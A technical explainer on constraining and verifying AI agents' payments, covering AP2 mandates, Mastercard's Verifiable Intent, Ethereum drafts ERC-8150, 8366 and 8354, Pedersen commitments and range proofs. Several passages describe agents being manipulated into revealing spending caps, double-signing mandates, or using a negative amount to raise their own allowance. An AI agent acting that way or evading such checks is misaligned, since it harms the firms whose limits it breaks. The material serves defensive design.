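If someone changed the pump order from $42,000 to $43,000 after step 3, the hash of the new order would not match the one in the mandates, so a matching hash gives the supplier good evidence that the approval was for this exact order. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a checkout standard that can be combined with AP2. Under UCP, a merchant that uses both must refuse to complete an order that lacks a checkout mandate.

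When the user is absent, approval comes in two stages. The user first signs "open" mandates, which set constraints and contain the agent's public key. Once the agent has found a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its private key. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on, so nobody can attach it to an open mandate with looser constraints. Those who check the purchase receive both mandates and test the closed one against the constraints. If they don't recognise a constraint, they must treat it as failed. The merchant can also ask for the user to return and approve the order personally.

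### What each party sees

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of $199 sneakers under a $200 limit. The open mandates last an hour, and the agent signs the closed ones within 20 seconds.

| Information | Merchant | Credential provider |
|---|---|---|
| Items ordered | Yes | No, only a hash of the checkout document |
| Price of $199 | Yes | Yes |
| Limit of $200 | No | Yes |
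| Description of the card | Not in its mandate | Yes |

The merchant does not see the limit on the amount because the checkout mandate has no field for it. An open checkout mandate can restrict merchants and items. The payment mandate contains the limit, along with any total budget and the permitted payees and cards.

This separation fails if the merchant is its own payment processor or credential provider, which AP2 allows, because the merchant can then see the limit. The token also passes through the merchant on its way to the processor, so if the token contains the open payment mandate, the merchant can read that mandate unless it is encrypted.

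The limit is no secret from the agent, which drafts the payment mandate and could still be talked into revealing it.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, so $200 is 20000 in the sample, but elsewhere it gives 100.50 as an example of a maximum. A credential provider that read 20000 as dollars would allow payments up to a hundred times the intended limit, and every signature would still be valid.

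### Revealing some signed fields and hiding others

A user willing to buy from any of several shops signs a list of them all, but AP2 requires the agent to show each merchant only the entry that merchant needs. AP2 takes this technique, called selective disclosure, from a credential format described in *SD-JWT VC* (2026), a draft by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards.

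Suppose the manufacturer has three approved suppliers, A, B and C. Its software picks a different random salt for each and computes

D₁ = H(salt₁, A), D₂ = H(salt₂, B), D₃ = H(salt₃, C).

The trusted surface puts the three hashes in the mandate in place of the names, then signs the mandate. The agent later gives supplier B the mandate, the name B and salt₂. Supplier B computes the hash, finds it in the mandate and checks the signature, which confirms that the manufacturer approved supplier B. Supplier B can see that there are two other entries, but the salts prevent it from identifying them by hashing its competitors' names. The trusted surface may also add decoy hashes so that supplier B cannot count the real ones.

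The hash of the checkout document needs similar protection so that the credential provider can't use it to guess the document's contents. AP2 requires the merchant to sign the document with a method that includes a random number. The hash covers the signature as well as the document, so the random number acts as a salt.

Selective disclosure does not work as well for a spending cap. The agent must either reveal the $50,000 cap to the supplier or provide only a hash, which the supplier cannot compare with the $42,000 payment. The cap can therefore stay hidden from a supplier that relies on it only if someone else reads it and does the comparison. In AP2, the credential provider does this. When it issues a payment token, the supplier can infer that the payment was within the cap, if there was one. Constraints are optional, and the supplier cannot tell from its own mandate whether the manufacturer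 set a cap.

To let the supplier check the amount itself, the manufacturer could sign a series of statements in advance, such as "payments up to $42,000 are allowed" and "payments up to $43,000 are allowed", continuing up to $50,000. The agent would reveal only the lowest statement that covers the payment. The supplier would learn that the cap is at least $42,000, which it could conclude from a successful payment anyway. AP2 has no constraint of this type. Anyone may define one, but a supplier whose software doesn't support it would have to reject the mandate. The method also wouldn't work for the monthly limit, because the remaining amount changes with every payment.

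### Mastercard's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, uses the same kind of signed fields as AP2 but defines more explicitly how the signatures are linked. Each layer contains the public key of whoever must sign the next layer.

| Layer | Who signs it | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | User's email address, last four digits of the card, key of the user's device | About a year |
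| 2, user present | User's device | Final order and payment details | About 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | User's device | Constraints, key of the agent | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user absent | Agent | Final order and payment details, in two separate parts | About 5 minutes |

In Mastercard's example, a user tells an agent to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse. The user's device signs these constraints in layer 2. After choosing the products, the agent signs one document with the payment details for the card network and another with the order for the merchant. Both contain the same hash of the order, so neither can be paired with a different purchase. The network can check the $300 limit without seeing the products. The merchant doesn't see the limit but can still check the order.

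According to an article on the website of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, no single participant sees the full record. The agent must be an exception, because it prepares both documents.

Software enforces the limits on amount, payee and merchant. Descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only for information. If the user had asked for a red racket and the agent bought a blue one for $150, the purchase would pass the software's checks.

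### Approvals that are used up, out of date or withdrawn

A valid signature does not show that an approval is unused. An agent with an open mandate for one order could sign closed mandates for two suppliers at once, and each supplier would see a valid approval. AP2 prohibits this, but the rule applies to the agent, which AP2 treats as a possible attacker. The AP2 documentation suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates but do not have to. Neither supplier sees the other's order, so each has to rely on one of these parties to reject the overlap.

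Running totals raise the same problem. AP2's budget constraint works only if whoever checks it adds up all earlier payments under the same mandate. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has drafted shared "Intent Services" for such cases, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. Payment companies could use these services to register and look up a consumer's instructions, such as a limit of $300 a month on groceries. If the manufacturer used such a service, one more organisation would know its limits.

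A mandate also preserves the rules as they were when the user signed it. If the manufacturer signs a 30-day mandate on Monday and removes the supplier from its approved list on Tuesday, the agent could keep buying from that supplier for four weeks, with valid evidence each time. An individual's draft submitted to the IETF makes the related criticism that Verifiable Intent's constraints authorise the action but do not tie it to the state of the world when the agent acts.

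The manufacturer can limit this risk by signing mandates that expire quickly, and AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task. If the old mandate hasn't expired, the manufacturer has to revoke it, and the supplier has to find out about the revocation. IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2025), an earlier draft of the credential format, lets a verifier ask a status provider whether a credential has been revoked, but makes this check optional. Thoughtworks argues that a revocation must quickly reach every agent, wallet and payment provider involved. A one-hour mandate largely avoids the problem, although someone at the manufacturer would have to sign a new one for almost every order.

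### Who signed, and for whom

AP2 offers two ways to show a supplier who gave the approval. In one, an issuer such as a bank gives the user a credential, and the user signs the mandates with their own key. In the other, the company that provides the agent asks the user, then signs the mandates with the company's key. The second is easier to set up, but the supplier has to trust that the provider asked the user and keeps the signing key away from the agent. A supplier that deals with agents from ten providers would have to decide whether to trust each one.

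The credential may not identify the principal well either. In one of AP2's examples, a purchase of a $150 rabbit, the user reveals the last four digits of the card, the card network and a credential number. That is enough for a pet shop, but a supplier shipping $42,000 of pumps would want the name of the company buying them.

Even a signature from a named employee would not show that the manufacturer allows them to approve $42,000. AP2 and Verifiable Intent were designed for people spending their own money, so the signer and the principal are the same person. In a company, internal rules determine who can approve a purchase, and Thoughtworks notes that some of these rules have never been written down. The supplier could ask for a second credential in which the company confirms the employee's role. Without one, the supplier may have to argue that the employee or the agent appeared to have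 authority, which is a legal question that no signature settles.

Mandates improve the supplier's position in a dispute. A merchant that has to prove a cardholder authorised an agent's order can produce the checkout mandate and the receipt. The payment mandate contains the hash of the same checkout document, so a card network can match the two mandates and compare what the user approved with what the user now disputes. However, neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent specifies how to resolve a dispute, so the networks still have to decide who bears the loss.

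### ERC-8150: proving that the payments match a signed batch

On a blockchain, a smart contract can check the approval and make the payments in one step. ERC-8150 is a proposed Ethereum standard for this. The user first signs a complete list of payments. Before any money moves, the agent must prove that the transactions it submits match the list.

Cheng and Liang explain the proposal with the example of Alice, who wants to pay 10, 150 and 35 USDC to three merchants. She signs a bundle that contains the three recipients and amounts, her address, the blockchain's identifier, an expiry time and a nonce. The agent prepares the transactions and spends two to five seconds generating a zero-knowledge proof that they match the bundle. A wallet contract then checks the proof, Alice's signature, the nonce and the expiry time. It makes all three payments, or cancels the whole batch if any check or payment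 fails. Alice gives the contract, but not the agent, permission to move her tokens.

Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. vincentcaptain, in *ERC-8150*, a forum post introducing the standard, puts the cost of verifying a proof at roughly 200,000 to 500,000 gas and asks whether this is acceptable. Cheng and Liang give a fixed cost of about 345,000 plus 65,000 per transfer, which makes

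345,000 + 3 × 65,000 = 540,000

for Alice's batch. If a unit of gas costs a billionth of an ether and ether is worth $2,500, she pays $1.35. When the network is busy and gas costs 20 times as much, she pays $27 to send $195. A developer who replied to the post considered the cost steep for single payments but reasonable for batches.

Alice may not need the proof. The contract receives the transactions unencrypted, including every recipient and amount, so it could apparently rebuild her bundle from them and check her signature directly. That would use far less gas. The proof does not hide the payments either, because they appear on the public blockchain.

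A proof would be more useful if Alice could sign a constraint, such as "pay these merchants at most 200 USDC in total", instead of a list. Another commenter asked whether the standard would support this, since many different transactions can satisfy the same instruction. As described, the standard requires an exact match, so the agent cannot choose a merchant or an amount after Alice has signed. It also cannot protect her from a mistake in the list, so if a manipulated invoice leads her to sign the wrong address, the proof will pass and the money will go there.

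### Who holds the secret

In AP2, Verifiable Intent and ERC-8150, the agent knows everything it needs to prepare the evidence. Two other proposals hide more. ERC-8366 lets a wallet's owner set a private spending limit, and ERC-8354 lets a third party apply a whole ruleset that neither the agent nor the counterparty can read. The more of the rules someone hides, the more the counterparty depends on the evidence. It can read an order the user signed to see what the user agreed to, but it can't spot a mistake in a secret ruleset that way.

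| Arrangement | Who holds the secret | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-signed intent: AP2 and Verifiable Intent | The user and the agent; the companies that check the payment also see the limit | The user signs the constraints or the final order; an agent acting alone also signs the final order | The merchant checks the order; the credential provider or card network checks the payment |
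| User-signed intent: ERC-8150 | The user and the agent, until the payments appear on the blockchain | The user signs the batch; the agent makes the proof | The wallet contract |
| Owner's private limit: ERC-8366 | The wallet's owner, and any software the owner trusts with the limit | Software that knows the limit | The wallet contract |
| Third party's secret ruleset: ERC-8354 | The third party that runs the policy engine | The policy engine | Whoever relies on the verdict, such as a smart contract |

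## Proving that an amount is within a limit without revealing amount or limit

The supplier cannot compare a hash of the manufacturer's cap with a $42,000 invoice, because hashes do not show which of two numbers is larger. A Pedersen commitment also hides a number, but anyone can add and subtract such commitments without knowing the numbers inside. This makes it possible to prove that a hidden amount is within a limit.

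### A commitment that allows arithmetic

A Pedersen commitment to an amount v is

C = vG + rH.

G and H are two fixed, public points on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. vG means v copies of G added together, and r is a long random number that works like a salt. The multiples of G repeat after q steps, where q is a prime number with more than 70 digits. A computer can calculate vG from v almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a large random v from vG. Cryptographers call recovering v from vG the discrete logarithm problem.

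C reveals nothing about v, however much computing power somebody has. For any other amount v′ there is a number r′ that gives the same C, so C fits $1 as well as it fits $10 million. The firm cannot switch to v′ later only because it cannot find r′. If it could, it would know that

vG + rH = v′G + r′H,

and could work out from this how many copies of G make up H, which is a discrete logarithm. Someone who had picked H as a known multiple of G could change committed amounts at will. Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017), in *Bulletproofs*, suggest generating the points with a hash function, so that nobody gets to pick them.

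A verifier who knows the cap can subtract the commitment from it:

cap·G − C = (cap − v)G − rH.

The result is a commitment to the headroom, the amount left under the cap. The verifier computes this commitment without learning v or relying on the firm.

If the manufacturer commits to payments of $42,000, $38,000 and $30,000, an auditor can add the three commitments to get a commitment to the total, $110,000. The manufacturer could then prove that the month's total is within $200,000 without revealing any individual payment, although the auditor would still need to know that no payment is missing. Confidential transactions, a design for hiding amounts on a blockchain, use the same addition to let anyone check that a transaction does not create money.

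### Why one cap needs two range proofs

In Gopalakrishna's trading firm, a risk agent has to confirm that a client's order is at most $10 million without learning that it is for $7.35 million. Proving that the headroom (the limit minus the order) is not negative would not rule out an order over the limit, because the numbers in a commitment run in a cycle of length q, like the hours on a clock, so −1 is the same as q − 1, a huge positive number.

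The firm therefore proves that the headroom lies in a range too small for any plausible negative number to wrap into. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019) explains that the range must be much smaller than the cycle but large enough for every valid amount. Gopalakrishna counts in cents and uses the range from 0 to 2³² − 1, which ends just below $42.95 million. The statement "v is at most the cap" becomes

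0 ≤ v < 2³² and 0 ≤ cap − v < 2³².

| Order | Amount in cents | Headroom in cents | Amount in range | Headroom in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.35 million | 735,000,000 | 265,000,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $12.5 million | 1,250,000,000 | −250,000,000, which wraps to q − 250,000,000 | Yes | No |
| −$5 million | −500,000,000, which wraps to q − 500,000,000 | 1,500,000,000 | No | Yes |

The $7.35 million order leaves headroom of $2.65 million, so both statements are true. The $12.5 million order would pass a check on the amount alone, because the amount is within the range, but its headroom is outside the range. Gopalakrishna's software will not produce a proof for that order, and someone who wrote different software to cheat would have only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

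The last row shows why the amount needs its own range proof. A negative order leaves plenty of headroom, so a check on the headroom alone would accept it. In the early version of Concordat, an agent could use a negative amount to raise its own allowance.

The guarantee against cheating holds only while the discrete logarithm problem is hard to solve. Someone who could solve it could reinterpret the commitment to $12.5 million as a commitment to $7.35 million and prove that it is under the cap. Bünz and colleagues warn that a quantum computer could do this. It could not recover the amounts from old commitments, because each commitment is consistent with every possible amount.

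### How a range proof works

Any whole number below 2³² can be written with 32 binary digits, or bits. In the simpler of Gopalakrishna's two programs, the prover commits to every bit separately:

Cᵢ = bᵢG + rᵢH.

The verifier multiplies each commitment by its bit's place value (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and adds the results to get the commitment to the full number. The prover then has to show that each bᵢ is 0 or 1, because a "bit" of 2 or −7 could produce a number outside the range.

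If the bit is 0, then Cᵢ = rᵢH. If it is 1, then Cᵢ − G = rᵢH. Either way, one of these two points is a multiple of H, and the prover knows which multiple. Schnorr's protocol proves such knowledge without revealing the number. For a point P = xH, it works as follows:

1. The prover picks a random number w and sends A = wH.
2. The verifier sends a random number e, the challenge.
3. The prover sends z = w + ex.
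4. The verifier checks that zH = A + eP.

Gopalakrishna gives an example with a cycle of only 11 steps. With x = 7, w = 3 and e = 5, z is 3 + 35 = 38, which wraps to 5. The verifier compares 5H with 3H + 5 × 7H = 38H, which is the same point. Since w is random, the verifier learns nothing about x from z. Someone who does not know x can prepare an A that works for one challenge, but has to guess the challenge before sending A.

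To prove that a value is a bit, the prover runs the protocol for both points at once and may split the challenge e into any two parts that add up to e. It can choose one part beforehand and use it to fake an answer for the point it knows nothing about. The other part then depends on e, so the prover needs a genuine answer for the other point. The verifier cannot tell which answer is fake, so it does not learn the bit. If the "bit" is 2, the prover must fake both answers, and the two parts it chose beforehand will almost certainly not add up to e.

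In practice, the verifier doesn't need to be online to send challenges. The prover computes them by hashing the statement and everything it has sent so far, which is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Bünz and colleagues stress that the hash must include the statement, because otherwise a dishonest prover can prove false statements.

Proving every bit separately takes 28.3 kilobytes for a 32-bit number. Bulletproofs, the method in Bünz and colleagues' paper, are much shorter. The prover puts all the bits into one commitment. Random weights combine all the conditions, such as "every bit is 0 or 1", into a single equation about two lists of 32 numbers. The prover then folds both lists in half repeatedly, from 32 numbers to 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, and sends two points at each fold. For an n-bit range, the proof consists of 2 log₂ n + 9 elements. With 32 bits and 32 bytes per element, that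 makes

(2 × 5 + 9) × 32 = 608 bytes.

Doubling the number of bits adds only one more fold, or 64 bytes.

### Gopalakrishna's proof gateway

Gopalakrishna built a system around these proofs so that agents within a company can check each other's data without exchanging it. A client's order amount is personal data, and the GDPR requires firms to use only the personal data necessary for a given purpose. The risk agent only needs to know whether the order is under the cap.

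A check goes through five steps:

1. The team responsible for the firm's rules publishes a signed rule with a version number, such as "the order amount is at most 1,000,000,000 cents". The gateway checks the signature on publication and again every time it reads the rule, so a manipulated agent cannot register a looser cap for itself.
2. When an agent requests a check, the gateway issues a record with a one-time number, the time, the rule's version, the names of both agents and the identifier of the order.
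3. A program next to the database fetches the amount, commits to it and makes the proof. It hashes the gateway's record into the challenges, so the proof is valid only for this request and this order.
4. The gateway, which contains no language model, verifies the proof against the signed rule.
5. The gateway adds an entry to the audit log and returns "allow" with a reference to that entry.

The log entry contains the commitment, a hash of the proof, the rule's version, the agents' names and the result, but not the amount. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, as in Erik P's proposal. An auditor who has the proof can verify it again years later. When the firm changes the cap, proofs made under the old version stop working, so the firm has to plan for requests already under way.

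Agents also need a way to send the proof. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and exchange messages with other agents through Agent2Agent (A2A). Both can identify the caller, but neither has a place for a proof about the data in a call. Gopalakrishna proposes an attachment called zk-attach/v0, which fits into an MCP tool call or an A2A message. It contains the rule's name and version, the gateway's record, the commitment and the proof. The call leaves out the amount or replaces it with a reference. If a rule requires a proof and the call has none, the server denies the call. As with any gateway, this protects the firm only if agents cannot take the same action another way. Neither protocol's standard includes the attachment.

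The proof includes the order's identifier but shows only that the committed amount is within the cap. If the database holds $12.5 million under that identifier and the prover commits to $7.35 million, the proof is valid even though the order is over the cap. Gopalakrishna prefers to prevent this by keeping the prover beside the database, out of the agent's reach, and having the database sign the commitment. He also proposes tying each proof to an attestation from an enclave.

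### What the gateway's measurements cover

In the paper's main results, a 32-bit proof is 608 bytes long and takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and about 1 millisecond to verify. These figures are for one range, but proving that an amount is within the cap requires two. A user can send two separate proofs or one proof that covers both ranges.

| Proof | Size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
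| One 32-bit range, as measured | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.02 ms |
| Two separate proofs, calculated | 1,216 bytes | 12.4 ms | 2.04 ms |
| Both ranges in one proof, estimated | 672 bytes | About 11.5 ms | About 1.8 ms |

The estimates in the last row come from the paper's measurements for a single 64-bit range, which involves the same number of bits. Gopalakrishna also gives 608 bytes as the size of the proof for the client's order, but a proof of both ranges cannot be that small. He describes both ranges in his method, so he most likely quoted the figure for one. A complete check with the simpler program took 1,514 milliseconds, almost exactly the sum of the 749 milliseconds of proving and 766 of verifying that he lists for a single range. That leaves no time for a second range unless the listed times already include it.

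Even twice the time would hardly matter, because the Bulletproofs version would still take only about 14 milliseconds, and Gopalakrishna allows 10 to 50 for a check during a tool call. Combining proofs saves more in larger batches. For sixteen 64-bit ranges, one combined proof takes up 928 bytes instead of 10,752, and verification takes 13.7 milliseconds instead of 28.5. Making the combined proof takes about 173 milliseconds, so a firm would do this in the background.

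Gopalakrishna's timings are plausible. He measured 11.5 milliseconds for proving a 64-bit range with an existing software library. The library's documentation, *bulletproofs 5.0.0*, gives 7.3 to 11.3 milliseconds on a desktop processor. But he measured his own prototype in a single run on one virtual processor, and he presents the results as evidence that the method is feasible, not as a benchmark for live systems.

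He also attacked the prototype himself. All 11 experiments came out as intended:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask for a proof of a $12.5 million order | The software refuses |
| Change one bit of a proof, or swap two of its commitments | The proof fails |
| Reuse a proof with another one-time number or rule version | The proof fails |
| Publish a rule without a signature or with the wrong key | The registry rejects it |
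| Edit an old log entry | The chain of hashes no longer matches |
| Use 2 as a "bit" and try 2,000 random forgeries | None passes |

In 19 further checks over live connections, the server refused calls that had no proof or a proof made for a different order. It used one log for both MCP and A2A, so an order admitted through one protocol appeared in the records of the other. These tests can catch programming errors, but they are little evidence that the system would withstand a skilled attacker. The 2,000 forgeries are no evidence of soundness, as Gopalakrishna acknowledges, because a scheme could be far too weak for payments and still withstand 2,000 random guesses. Soundness depends on the mathematical proofs behind the methods he used.

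### ERC-8366: a public payment under a private cap

The risk agent in the gateway knows the cap but not the amount. The pump supplier knows that it is owed $42,000, but the manufacturer wants to hide the cap from it. Pedersen commitments could handle this case too. The manufacturer would commit to the cap, the supplier would subtract 42,000·G from the commitment, and a range proof would show that the difference is not negative. Under ERC-8366, a wallet contract on Ethereum checks such a proof. ERC-8366 does not specify the type of commitment, and its example uses a hash.

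The wallet's owner starts by registering a policy, which has three parts:

- a one-time number, or nonce, which the eventual payment must carry
- a commitment to the secret details, such as the cap
- the address of a verifier contract, which can check proofs for one particular circuit

Only the owner can register or revoke a policy. The owner registers the commitment together with the verifier, so nobody can check a proof from one circuit against a commitment meant for another.

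When the agent proposes a payment, the wallet looks up the policy with the same nonce. It then assembles the public inputs itself and calls the verifier contract to check the proof. A circuit can have other public inputs, but each must come from the payment, the blockchain or the registration. If the agent could supply an input such as "approved: yes" itself, the proof would not show that the payment complies with the policy.

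Facts from outside sources go into the witness. For instance, the policy may require a price quote signed by the supplier. The commitment then includes the supplier's public key, and the circuit uses that key to check the quote's signature. Someone who stole the supplier's signing key could sign false price quotes but could not change who gets paid.

junbeomlee suggests using the same method for a person's approval. The circuit could require a reviewer's signature above a secret threshold, so that outsiders could not tell which payments needed one. A day's delay might still give it away.

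The example in the draft uses Groth16 proofs instead of Bulletproofs. Groth16 proofs are cheaper for a smart contract to check, but every new circuit needs a setup with secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. By vincentcaptain's gas estimate, checking a Groth16 proof costs $0.50 to $1.25 at the prices assumed for Alice's batch. That is trivial for a $42,000 payment, but most agent payments over x402 are for ten cents or less and would need a much cheaper network.

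Circuits can have the same kind of wrapping error as range proofs. Ethereum's usual hash has 256 bits, but numbers in a common type of circuit wrap at roughly 2²⁵⁴. Commenters on the draft point out that about 81% of hashes would therefore change if a programmer loaded each one as a single number.

### One policy, one payment, settled through x402

Each policy authorises exactly one payment. Once the agent has received the supplier's x402 terms, the payment goes like this:

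1. The agent writes a payment authorisation that uses the policy's nonce. It attaches the proof where a signature would normally go.
2. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the USDC contract.
3. The USDC contract sees that the payer is a contract and asks the wallet whether the "signature" is valid.
4. The wallet recomputes the hash of the payment details, compares it with the one the USDC contract sent, and checks the proof.
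5. If everything matches, the USDC contract transfers the money and marks the nonce as used.

According to junbeomlee, suppliers and facilitators do not have to change anything, because to them the proof is just a signature. Anyone can also check for free in advance whether the wallet would accept a payment. The supplier should still wait for the money before shipping the pumps, because the owner can revoke the policy until the payment settles.

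Because the USDC contract accepts each nonce only once, a manipulated agent can misuse a policy for one payment at most. It cannot split a $90,000 invoice into two payments unless the owner has registered two policies. But the standard has no running total, so if the manufacturer registers five policies with a $50,000 cap each, the agent can spend $250,000 and break the $200,000 monthly limit. The manufacturer could prevent this by keeping no more than $200,000 in the wallet, but the balance is public, so anyone could guess the limit from it.

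A public test program runs 33 tests with a real Groth16 proof, and a commenter on the forum reports that all of them pass. The tests show that the contract follows the draft, but not that a given firm's circuit expresses its rules correctly.

### What a successful payment reveals about the cap

When the manufacturer pays $42,000 under ERC-8366, everyone can see the payer, the recipient and the amount, and can conclude that the cap for this payment was at least $42,000. The blockchain doesn't show how much higher the cap might be, but someone who can send invoices to the agent may still find it by querying the agent repeatedly.

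The registration can reveal more than the payment does. In the draft's example, the commitment is an unsalted hash of the circuit's version, the cap and the key that signs the supplier's quotes, so someone who knows the version and that key could guess the cap from the hash. Equal commitments would also show that two policies have the same cap. The manufacturer can avoid both problems by using a circuit that adds a fresh salt to each commitment.

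The verifier contract's address is also public. Everyone who uses the same circuit can share one verifier, so outsiders may be able to tell from the address what kind of rule applies, such as a cap combined with a signed quote.

An x402 payment normally looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised USDC transfer, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). A payment under ERC-8366 stands out because its nonce matches the one in the wallet's registration. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes how the supplier's server and the facilitator also receive a web address, a description and a reason for each payment as readable text. If the agent writes "pumps, approved up to $50,000" as the reason, both can read the limit that the proof was meant to hide.

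In junbeomlee's design, the agent makes the proof, so it has access to the cap. A supplier could trick the agent into revealing the cap, but not into exceeding it.

### TIVA: hiding both the price and the limit

Acharya's smart-contract wallet is part of a proposal called TIVA (Trustless Intent Verification for Autonomous Agents). An agent would prove that it has a mandate signed by the user and that the price is within the mandate's limit, without revealing the price or the limit.

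This would hide the price in the proof, but not necessarily in the payment. In Acharya's example, observers see that an agent paid $50 to a service, and only the limit and the other terms of the mandate stay hidden. A wallet that pays in ordinary tokens has to state the amount publicly, which is why junbeomlee left the amount public in ERC-8366. To hide the price in the payment too, TIVA would need a payment system that conceals amounts, such as one based on confidential transactions. The wallet would also have to check that the hidden amount in the payment matches the one in the proof. Otherwise, an agent could prove that $50 is within the limit and then pay $500.

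*PrivateX402*, a design posted on an Ethereum research forum, keeps individual payments off the blockchain. To pay several agents, a user deposits one sum and sets a secret maximum for each agent. The user proves that the maximums add up to the deposit, then pays with signed receipts exchanged only with the agent being paid. The public sees the deposit but not how the user has divided it. The user must also put up collateral worth 50% of the deposit, and loses it by cheating at settlement.

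Acharya has not built TIVA and leaves a prototype on a live blockchain to future work, so the cost of its proofs and the time an agent would need to make one are unknown.

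## Proving that an action passed a whole set of secret rules

A range proof can show that $42,000 is under a hidden cap, but the cap is only one of the manufacturer's rules. The supplier must also be on the approved list, the payment must fit within the monthly limit, and the manufacturer may change its rules every week. ERC-8354, the draft Ethereum standard of July 2026, checks an agent's action against the whole secret ruleset at once. A policy engine applies the rules in private and proves that the answer was "allow". junbeomlee calls this the reverse of ERC-8366, where the untrusted agent makes the proof.

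### Three conditions in one proof

Let R be the ruleset and a the details of the proposed payment. The proof shows that the engine knows an R and an a for which

H(R) is in a public registry of policies,

H(a) = A,

Eval(R, a) = allow.

Here A is the hash of the payment that is about to go out, and Eval is the program that applies the rules.

Without the first condition, the engine could invent rules to suit the payment. Without the second, an approval for $42 could release $42,000. The third condition is the check itself, and the program must compute the result rather than take it as an input.

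### The pump payment under ERC-8354

Suppose the manufacturer keeps its money in a smart contract that pays out only after an approved verdict. The manufacturer first registers a "policy domain", which names the program that applies its rules and the contract that can verify that program's proofs. It then hashes its rules and enters the hash in a public registry defined by another draft standard, ERC-7812. The registry condenses all its entries into a single hash, the root. Any change to an entry changes the root, and a short calculation can show that a given entry is included in the root.

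The agent proposes to have the USDC contract transfer 42,000,000,000 base units, or $42,000, to the supplier. The policy engine applies the rules and issues a proof together with a verdict, which has nine fields:

| Field | Content for the pump payment |
|---|---|
| Agent | The purchasing agent's number in an identity registry |
| Domain | The manufacturer's policy domain |
| Policy root | The registry root that covers the hash of the current rules |
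| Action hash | A, the hash of this transfer to this supplier |
| Executor | The paying contract, which alone may use the verdict |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after the check, for example |
| Single-use value | A number that works only once, known as a nullifier |
| Decision | 1, meaning "allow" |
| Kind | 0, meaning "allowed"; 1 to 3 stand for the three kinds of refusal |

All nine fields are public inputs, so the proof fails if anyone alters one of them. The action hash is

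A = H(chain, domain, agent, target, value, H(call), n).

The target is the USDC contract, and the value is zero because the payment involves no ether. The call contains the supplier's address and the amount. The action number n goes up by one with each of the agent's payments. Including the chain and the domain prevents anyone from using the verdict on another blockchain or under another ruleset.

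The agent submits the verdict and the proof to the paying contract. The contract computes A from the payment it is about to make and stops if the verdict contains a different hash. It then calls a second contract, the guard, which Fatonie and colleagues require to make nine checks in this order:

1. The decision and the kind agree, so "allow" cannot come with a kind of refusal.
2. The agent exists in the identity registry, if the domain has named one.
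3. The domain is still active.
4. The decision is "allow".
5. The executor is submitting the verdict, or has signed it for someone else to submit.
6. The verdict has not expired.
7. Nobody has used the single-use value before.
8. The policy root is current, or the firm replaced it only recently.
9. The proof is valid for this domain's program and these nine fields.

If a check fails, the whole transaction fails. Otherwise the guard marks the single-use value as used, and the paying contract transfers the money in the same transaction. The payment is public. However, a participant in the forum discussion of *ERC-8301*, a proposal on how agents carry out actions, says that combining the two standards can keep the action private as well as the rules.

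None of the nine checks compares the verdict with the payment. The guard never receives the payment details, so whoever programs the paying contract must add this comparison. In Fatonie and colleagues' discussion thread, one of the standard's authors called this arrangement a "footgun" because a mistake could break the link between verdict and payment without causing an error message. He proposed passing the payment details to the guard, but the specification of 26 August still doesn't do so.

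### Copied, late and repeated approvals

A transaction waits in a public queue before the network processes it, and anyone can copy a verdict from that queue. If the verdict named no executor, the copier could submit it to the guard first. The guard would mark it as used, and the real payment would fail. When the verdict names the paying contract as executor, the guard accepts it only from that contract. The copier could still submit the verdict to the paying contract, but that would only pay the supplier, with the copier covering the transaction fee.

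The executor may also sign a verdict so that anyone can submit it. Fatonie and colleagues consider this safe because every submitter triggers the same payment. However, someone who copies both the verdict and the signature could apparently call the guard directly, which would use up the verdict without making the payment. A firm can avoid this by naming the paying contract as executor and not using signatures.

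The expiry time prevents payments based on expired approvals. If the engine approves the pump payment on Monday with a verdict that lasts ten minutes, and the manufacturer cancels the order on Tuesday, the agent cannot use that verdict to pay the supplier on Wednesday.

The action number distinguishes otherwise identical payments. The manufacturer may buy the same pumps at the same price next month. Without the number, both payments would have the same hash, and an approval for one would also be valid for the other.

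The single-use value stops the agent from submitting one verdict twice. The proof program computes this value from the domain, the agent, the action hash and the action number. If the engine could choose the value, it could issue several for one payment, and the guard would accept each of them once.

None of these fields covers the monthly limit. The engine gets the month's total from the accounting system, and the standard does not tie that figure to anything public. Someone who controlled the engine could enter a total of zero and still get a valid proof. Fatonie and colleagues leave spending totals to a separate proposal, ERC-8312.

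### One program for every ruleset

If an engineer built the manufacturer's rules directly into a circuit, each change to the rules would produce a new circuit with a new verification key, the data a verifier needs to check its proofs. The firm would then have to deploy a new verifier contract on every blockchain it uses. With weekly changes and three blockchains, it would need 156 deployments a year.

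ERC-8354 instead requires an interpreter, a fixed program that reads the rules as hidden data. A simplified ruleset might look like this:

| What to test | Test | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most | $50,000 |
| Payee | On the list | Suppliers A, B and C |
| Contract length | At most | 12 months |

The interpreter goes through the rows and returns "allow" if the action passes every test that applies to it. To drop supplier C, the manufacturer edits one row and publishes a new hash, without changing the interpreter or its verifier.

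This also lets outsiders inspect the program without seeing the rules. If the rules were part of the circuit, a supplier checking it would have to read the cap and the supplier list. ERC-8366 is a compromise, because each of its circuits makes the type of rule public but can hide the numbers.

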